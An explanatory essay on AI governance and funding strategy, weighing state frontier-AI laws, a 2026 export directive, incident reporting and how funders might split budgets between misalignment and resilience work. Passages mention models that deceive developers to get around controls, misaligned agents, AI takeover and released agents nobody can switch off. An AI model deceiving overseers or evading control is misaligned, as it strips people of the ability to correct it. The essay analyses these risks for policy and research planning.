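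The laws are deliberately similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way. One useful difference is that New York lets a new office make detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These laws suit the general-agent-first order better than the economic-transformation-first order. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A narrow surveillance tool could change a whole country without meeting this definition.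 The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection against officials who use AI to concentrate power. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the European Union's rules cover more models and add societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

Audit requirements have been the hardest to pass. CSIS reports that California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, while New York legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Legislators have also abandoned an earlier California proposal to require that developers be able to shut down a model completely, an ability that could be very useful if a general agent went wrong.

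Only Illinois requires annual audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to unredacted documents and barred them from having a financial interest in the developer. They would check whether the developer complied with the law, including its own published framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. But an auditor who reads the unredacted documents is better placed to notice a problem than someone who reads only the public summary.

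California's incident reporting law worked badly when the Hugging Face break-in put it to the test. Arnold and Llerena explain that all three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, three of which require actual harm such as an injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Each condition is open to argument, and the last is probably the hardest to meet. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether it has to report, even though the report is meant to prompt a government investigation.

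Legislators had made this outcome more likely. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of the revenue above which the law counts a developer as large.

Politico reported that the break-in fell outside California's rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. It also let in outside investigators, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. Voluntary disclosure is better than none, but here the company could decide which questions the investigators would ask.

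Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and failed safeguards, even when nobody is hurt. They also want governments to have investigative powers and more information about unreleased models. To limit the burden, a developer could send a short notice first and the details after dealing with the problem. These changes would help most if general agents come first, and would do little harm otherwise. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to toughen the law.

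States can revise these laws fairly easily. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the main definitions. The federal government may also try to undo these laws. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A planner who supports a state law should therefore also press for the same duties in any federal law that replaces it.

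### The federal action of June 2026

The American government had generally opposed new AI rules until Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Its June executive order created only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government early access to their models.

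On 12 June, according to CSIS, the government also used compulsion, issuing an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. After that, a company might reasonably doubt that giving the government early access was entirely voluntary.

The directive has all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks to some degree. Mythos had shown a dangerous ability, but the government acted before there was evidence that the model had caused serious harm. The burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the executive acted without new legislation, although export controls have a basis in law. The state laws have these marks to a much lesser degree, since legislatures passed them and they mostly require companies to disclose information.

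The government can lift a directive like this very quickly, but its effect on companies' behaviour may last much longer. In the transformation-first order, some people fear that officials will use this kind of power to reward friendly companies. In the general-agent-first order, it could delay the spread of a dangerous agent, but controlling who may use a released model doesn't make the developer's own research safer.

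A law could keep much of the benefit with less of the danger by setting published capability thresholds, giving the government 30 days to test a model and requiring a court to approve any longer delay. It could also expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly for building the capacity to govern transformative AI while its abilities and risks are still very uncertain. Without that capacity, an official alarmed by a test result may have no option except a blunt export control.

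### Ten measures compared

The scores below are judgements, ranging from −2 (serious harm) to +2 (a lot of help). The general-agent-first column assumes that agents improve quickly inside the organizations that develop them. Someone who expects agents to improve and spread slowly would score open release higher and a pause lower.

People can make several of the riskier measures easier to reverse. A developer could publish an older model's weights after outsiders have tested it for a year, while keeping its newest weights private. It still couldn't take the old weights back, but it would know much more about the model before releasing it.

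| Measure | If transformation comes first | If general agents come first | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports that include internal use and near misses | +1: reveal new kinds of misuse, but may miss narrow tools | +2: give outsiders an early view of unreleased agents | Easily, by amending the law |
| Independent audits of developers | +1: make it harder to hide poor safeguards | +2: check the companies where danger may appear first | Easily, though secrets that leak stay out |
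| Technical staff in government | +2: help agencies choose and check AI services | +2: can understand a warning and act on it quickly | Easily, but rebuilding a team takes years |
| Faster patching, DNA screening and disease detection | +2: limit harm from many attackers | +1: limit misuse, but may fail against superhuman agents | Mostly; the equipment is useful anyway |
| Alignment and monitoring research | +1: makes AI services more reliable | +2: addresses the main danger directly | No, published methods stay public, but most do little harm |
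| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | +1: keeps people who can spot errors or refuse orders, at some cost in speed | +2: limits what a misaligned agent can do | Easy to lift, but hard to restore once the staff have left |
| Staged access for defenders | +1: speeds up repairs, but favours approved organisations | +1: slows early spread, but not internal use | Easily, by widening access |
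| Government approval before release | −1: delays useful products and lets officials favour some companies | +1: buys time outside the developer, but little inside it | Quickly in law, though those who benefit may resist |
| Verified pause in training more capable models | −1: delays benefits and may entrench the leading companies | +2: gives alignment research time, if verification works | Yes, but development may resume in a rush |
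| Open release of the most capable models | +1: spreads power and helps outside research, but also helps attackers | −2: lets anyone run agents that nobody else can monitor or switch off | No, because nobody can recall released weights |

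## Dividing money and people between the two orders

A foundation that favors both alignment research and disease detection still has to decide how much to give each. That depends on how likely each order is and on *leverage*, the good an effort does if that order occurs.

### Probability times leverage

Suppose a foundation director thinks there is a 70% chance that economic transformation comes before general agents. She also thinks that spending her next million dollars on preparing for the correct order would do three times as much good if general agents come first, because fewer people are preparing for that. Multiplying each probability by the relative good done gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for transformation first and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for general agents first, so the next million should go to preparing for the order she considers less likely.

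This rule applies only to the next million, not to the whole budget. Once the best general-agent projects are funded, another million does less good there, and at some point it would do more good if spent on the transformation-first case.

In their January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor apply the same rule to their three dates for the full automation of AI research. They leave the probability of each date to the reader and estimate only leverage. They also separate work that prevents an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if no takeover happens, such as preventing coups:

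value of preventing takeover = cut in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

value of improving the future = gain in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

Reducing the risk of AI takeover and improving the future without one each become more valuable as the other succeeds. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20% and a future without one is worth 50 points out of a possible 100. Cutting the risk by two percentage points adds 0.02 × 50 = 1 point. Making that future two points better adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points. If the risk were 60%, the same cut would still add 1 point, but the same improvement would add only 0.8.

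To compare the value of preventing takeover at different dates, MacAskill and Taylor estimated the chance of a future close to the best possible if there is no takeover. They multiplied four chances: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that the world avoids other catastrophes such as a great war, that enough people with good values have power, and that those people don't go badly wrong when they reflect or bargain with others.

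| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the ranking. Her estimates are three to five times MacAskill's, mainly because she is much more optimistic that people with good values will have power (57% against 16% in the 2027 case). Only the ratios between cases affect where to work, and those ratios differ less. Preventing takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. A researcher would therefore need to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 case.

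MacAskill and Taylor think they could easily have put 2027 on top if they had made the estimates on a different day. The ratios are also fairly small, so if someone thinks one date is three times as likely as another, that will usually matter more than a 30% or 50% difference in the value of the future.

### Why researchers and funders may choose differently

If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, experienced alignment researchers will be scarce. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time, because new organisations need managers and new researchers need training. Experienced researchers can start on urgent problems immediately, so MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers should concentrate on the possibility that automation comes early.

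They advise funders who want to prevent takeover to focus on a time closer to 2035. Funders could then expand programmes gradually, and might have a long period in which to use AI systems as researchers under human control. Resources could also grow in the meantime. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years.

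A funder who saves for later has to choose investments carefully. MacAskill and Taylor note that shares in today's leading AI companies do best if AI advances quickly. If progress is slower, investors might lose interest or new companies might overtake the current leaders. A foundation that holds AI shares because it expects slow progress and wants to spend the money in 2035 could therefore lose much of it if that expectation is right.

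MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future plan for later dates such as 2045, because they think the world is more likely to have avoided takeover by then. Some projects also need the time. Recruiting secondary school students does little good if the critical period is next year, and a politician in a state legislature may need a decade to reach national office. But detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI advances quickly.

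### Hedging against an early date

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is well known for expecting AI early, spreads his estimates widely. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would therefore have about a two-thirds chance of being wrong.

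Ord recommends hedging, which means giving an early date somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and started betting on an early date, although he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

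He worries that they neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. His example is a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the best alternative is worth half as much as the book, he should still write the book.

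Ord made that estimate before the mathematical results of 2026 and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Someone who now puts the chance at one in two would count only half the book's value, and the same alternative would be as good as the book. Ord's method still works with the higher figure but rules out more projects.

Someone could accept Ord's wide range of dates and still think that most people should prepare for the early ones. If AI arrives soon, the world will look much as it does now, so people can make more specific plans. Early arrival is also probably riskier, so there may be more risk to remove. And work aimed at an early date tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

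That last argument is probably the most useful for choosing between the two orders. A team that learns to monitor agents inside an AI company could later monitor a bank's agents, but a team that has spent five years helping clinics install software updates would find it harder to switch to auditing a training run. This slightly favours work on misalignment, even for someone who expects economic transformation to come first. The argument from risk is weaker, because a world can be so dangerous that nobody has much chance of helping.

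Forethought argues that only people working now can influence the earliest changes, and that more people will pay attention to AI over time. This is a reason to work on whichever comes first, whether that is economic tools or general agents. But Forethought accepts that some later problems need an early start, and that small changes usually come before large ones. A funder who always worked on the next change might never get to the one that mattered most.

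### From dates to orders

MacAskill, Taylor and Ord all compare dates. Forethought's essay on the first type of transformative AI compares sequences but doesn't attach numbers to them. MacAskill and Taylor's figures for 2027 and 2045 are an imperfect substitute for general-agent-first and transformation-first figures. They expect little adoption in the 2027 case and a great deal in the 2045 case, but the two cases also differ in several ways that have nothing to do with order.

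China is the main reason Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates fall after 2035. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% in the 2027 case and 50% in the 2045 case, and both think China would be much more likely than the United States to end up with extremely concentrated power. If cheap AI services transformed the economy by 2031 and general agents followed in 2033, China would have had only a few more years to catch up, so the 2045 figures would be too pessimistic about transformation coming first.

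The growth of money and expertise also depends on how much time passes before general agents arrive. A general agent could arrive in 2040, before hospitals and courts had adopted AI to any great extent. By then, alignment researchers would have worked on the problem for another fourteen years. Experience with AI depends more on which comes first. If governments and firms have used capable AI for years before general agents arrive, they will have had practice at dealing with it, whatever the date.

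Funders would therefore be safer using MacAskill and Taylor's method than their numbers. A careful funder could estimate leverage for each order twice, once assuming it arrives early and once assuming it arrives late. But that would take twice as many guesses, and most would be no better than the original ones.

### A budget of 100 units

In an invented example, a funder uses the rule to divide 100 units of money among work on misalignment, resilience against misuse and other shocks, and measures useful in both orders, such as technical staff in government. The good done in each area is a payoff number multiplied by the square root of the units spent there, so four times the money does twice as much good.

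| Area | Payoff if transformation comes first | Payoff if general agents come first |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 1 | 4 |
| Resilience | 4 | 1 |
| Useful in both | 2 | 2 |

If the funder puts the chance that economic transformation comes first at 40%, the expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 for misalignment work, 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 for resilience work, and 2 for measures useful in both orders.

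In the best split, moving a unit from one area to another gains nothing. If an area has expected payoff *a* and already has *x* units, the next unit adds about

*a* / (2√*x*).

This is equal across areas only when √*x* is proportional to *a*, so each area's share of the budget is proportional to the square of its expected payoff. The squares are 7.84, 4.84 and 4, which add up to 16.68, so misalignment gets 7.84/16.68, or 47%.

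| Chance that transformation comes first | Misalignment | Resilience | Useful in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 5 | 19 |
| 40% | 47 | 29 | 24 |
| 50% | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| 70% | 21 | 56 | 23 |
| 100% | 5 | 76 | 19 |

The budget for measures that are useful in either order hardly changes with the probability that economic transformation comes first, so a funder can commit that money before deciding which order is more likely. The rest of the budget depends heavily on that probability. Raising the probability from 40% to 70% cuts the misalignment budget by more than half.

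Much of this spreading comes from the square root, which makes the first few units in any area extremely valuable. That is why resilience gets 5 units even when the funder is certain that general agents will come first. If doubling the money always doubled the good, the funder would put everything into misalignment at 40% and everything into resilience at 70%, and would never fund measures useful in both. If good grew with the 0.8 power of money, an assumption between these two, the split at 40% would be 67, 20 and 13.

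A square root seems reasonable for a field with many separate projects, where the best ones get money first. It fits poorly for projects that work only when complete. If only half of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the other half, and a half-built vaccine factory makes no vaccine. A small funder may do more good by finishing one such project than by following the table.

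The best split depends on the payoffs as well as the probability. If work on misalignment transfers well, its payoff when transformation comes first might be 2 instead of 1. With a 40% chance that transformation comes first, the best split then becomes 54, 25 and 21.

Few funders control the whole budget. If other people have already committed 60 units to misalignment and 10 to each of the other areas, a foundation with the last 20 should give about 12 to resilience, 8 to measures useful in both orders, and nothing to misalignment, even if it considers misalignment the most important problem. This is why Ord cares about the whole community's portfolio. Funders therefore first need to find out what everyone else is funding, which nobody seems to know very well.

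The same reasoning applies to people, but their time is harder to divide than money. Someone who spends 47% of her time on alignment and 29% on disease detection will probably be mediocre at both. It is better for each person to specialise while employers, funders and career advisers watch the overall balance. People should also give more weight to their existing skills. An epidemiologist who decides that general agents will come first is still likely to do more good in epidemiology for several years.

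### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

All these splits depend on a subjective probability. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but they can calculate how often to expect one from physics and from thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they must rely on judgement.

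Experts' estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%.

We also can't just trust the forecaster with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are perfect except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this one was worse. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

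This is a serious problem for a government that wants to ban something because of a 5% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democracy must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a number nobody can explain doesn't justify it. But they object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy". Their objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to a foundation that divides its grants between two possible futures.

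Which order will occur is also a better subject for forecasting than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasts about AI milestones and economic effects if forecasters define the outcome clearly. People can check within a few years whether productivity growth has tripled or whether a system can do nine in ten freelance projects.

Their objection is harder to answer for the payoffs. They point out that it can be unclear whether a policy will help or harm, as well as by how much. The example assumes that every area does at least some good, so before using it a funder has to remove measures that might do serious harm. Nobody has measured whether misalignment work is four times as valuable in one order as in the other.

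### Choosing without a probability

A funder who distrusts the probability can ask how badly each split could turn out. *Regret* is how much less a split achieves than the best split for the order that occurs. In the example, the best possible result in either order is 45.8.

| Split (misalignment / resilience / both) | Result if transformation comes first | Regret | Result if general agents come first | Regret |
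|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 / 38 / 24 | 40.6 | 5.2 | 40.6 | 5.2 |
| 47 / 29 / 24 | 38.2 | 7.6 | 42.6 | 3.2 |
| 21 / 56 / 23 | 44.1 | 1.7 | 35.4 | 10.4 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 | 35.8 | 40.0 | 5.8 |

The split of 38, 38 and 24 has the smallest worst-case regret, about 5 in either order. Spending everything on misalignment risks a regret of about 36. It does slightly worse than the balanced split even when general agents come first, because the last units spent on misalignment achieve so little.

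The balanced split also loses little when a better estimate of the probability would favor a different split. A funder who used it when the right figure was 40% would get 99.5% of the best expected result, and at 70% would get 98%. So it isn't worth spending a year arguing about whether the chance is 40% or 55%. A funder would lose much more by putting everything on one order.

This method doesn't need a probability for each order, but it still depends on the payoffs, which no formula can determine. If misalignment work had a payoff of 10 instead of 4 when general agents come first, the split with the smallest worst-case regret would be about 63, 25 and 12. People who think a takeover would be far worse than anything else on the list will still want to spend more on preventing it.

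Minimising regret is also too cautious when there is good evidence about which order is more likely. If productivity were growing at four times its normal rate and progress towards general agents had stalled, it would be silly to keep treating the two orders alike. The balanced split is a sensible starting point for someone who doesn't know which will come first, provided they decide in advance what evidence would make them change it.

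### Deciding when to change the split

A trigger is a measured value, chosen in advance, at which a planner changes plans. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, partly because of automation. The earlier rate is the fastest progress Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's improvements are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a double-speed year's are worth an 81-fold increase.

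*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. The words "or expect" mattered on 10 November, when the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

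If Anthropic had relied on observation alone, it would still have been waiting. One day before the announcement, it published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold. Its July models were an even closer call. In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 0.03, so a trigger set at exactly two could easily fire months late.

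Outsiders can't check a threshold that rests on a company's expectations. Forecasts for future models are among the evidence that Anthropic stopped METR from describing. Anthropic hasn't announced which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. A company could also announce such a threshold early to impress investors, or late to avoid extra work. A funder should take the announcement seriously but not use it as the only trigger.

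The harm from a late trigger depends on how long the response takes. If a foundation had waited nearly four months for METR's review of the July models, then taken three months to make grants, and the recipients had taken six months to hire, the new staff would have started almost thirteen months after the models existed. If research were moving at double speed, more than two years of ordinary progress would have happened in that time.

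Anthropic's response will take time too. Its plan includes ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development that AI systems can search for problems, and systematic alignment assessments. The policy doesn't require the company to stop training models. According to the policy, thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure might be sensible, with less demanding versions of the same precautions.

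A funder can do the same by moving a little money on weak evidence and more on strong evidence. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the units come from the same budget of 100.

| Reading | Small shift of 5 units | Larger shift of 10 more units |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3% in November 2026 | To misalignment at 60% | To misalignment at 80% |
| Speed of AI research inside a developer, about double at Anthropic | To misalignment if a second developer doubles its speed | To misalignment if any developer triples its speed |
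| Share of US businesses using AI, up about 7 points in eleven months | To resilience if it rises 15 points in a year | To resilience if it rises 25 points in a year |
| Productivity growth | To resilience if it doubles for two quarters | To resilience if it doubles for a year |

Even the higher trigger score on the Remote Labor Index is set below the 90% that might indicate a general agent, because a funder who waited for 90% would be preparing for an agent that already existed. The economic triggers are more likely to be late, because many decisions about jobs and government contracts will already have been made by the time productivity growth has doubled for a year. AI adoption gives earlier notice, although much of that adoption may be trivial.

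Some triggers will be false alarms, but these do fairly little harm. Suppose the evidence seems to lower the chance of transformation-first from 40% to 20%, and the funder moves to the best split for 20%, which is 64, 14 and 22. If the right figure was 40% all along, the move lowers the expected result by about 2%. In this simple model, failing to move when the change is real lowers it by about the same amount. But missing a real change may be harder to fix, because the funder can correct a false alarm next year but may not get another chance to respond to a real change.

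If ability and adoption both jump at once, the shifts in the table cancel out and the split stays the same. But the funder should probably spend the whole budget faster, since there will be less time for it to do good.

Moving people between the two orders requires an earlier trigger than moving money. A foundation can move a million dollars in a week if it has already chosen the recipient, but it can't train an alignment researcher that quickly. It could pay now for a few people to learn a second field. It could also agree with several organisations on grants that start automatically when a trigger is met. An organisation with a signed agreement, a list of candidates and an approved plan could begin work within weeks instead of nine months.
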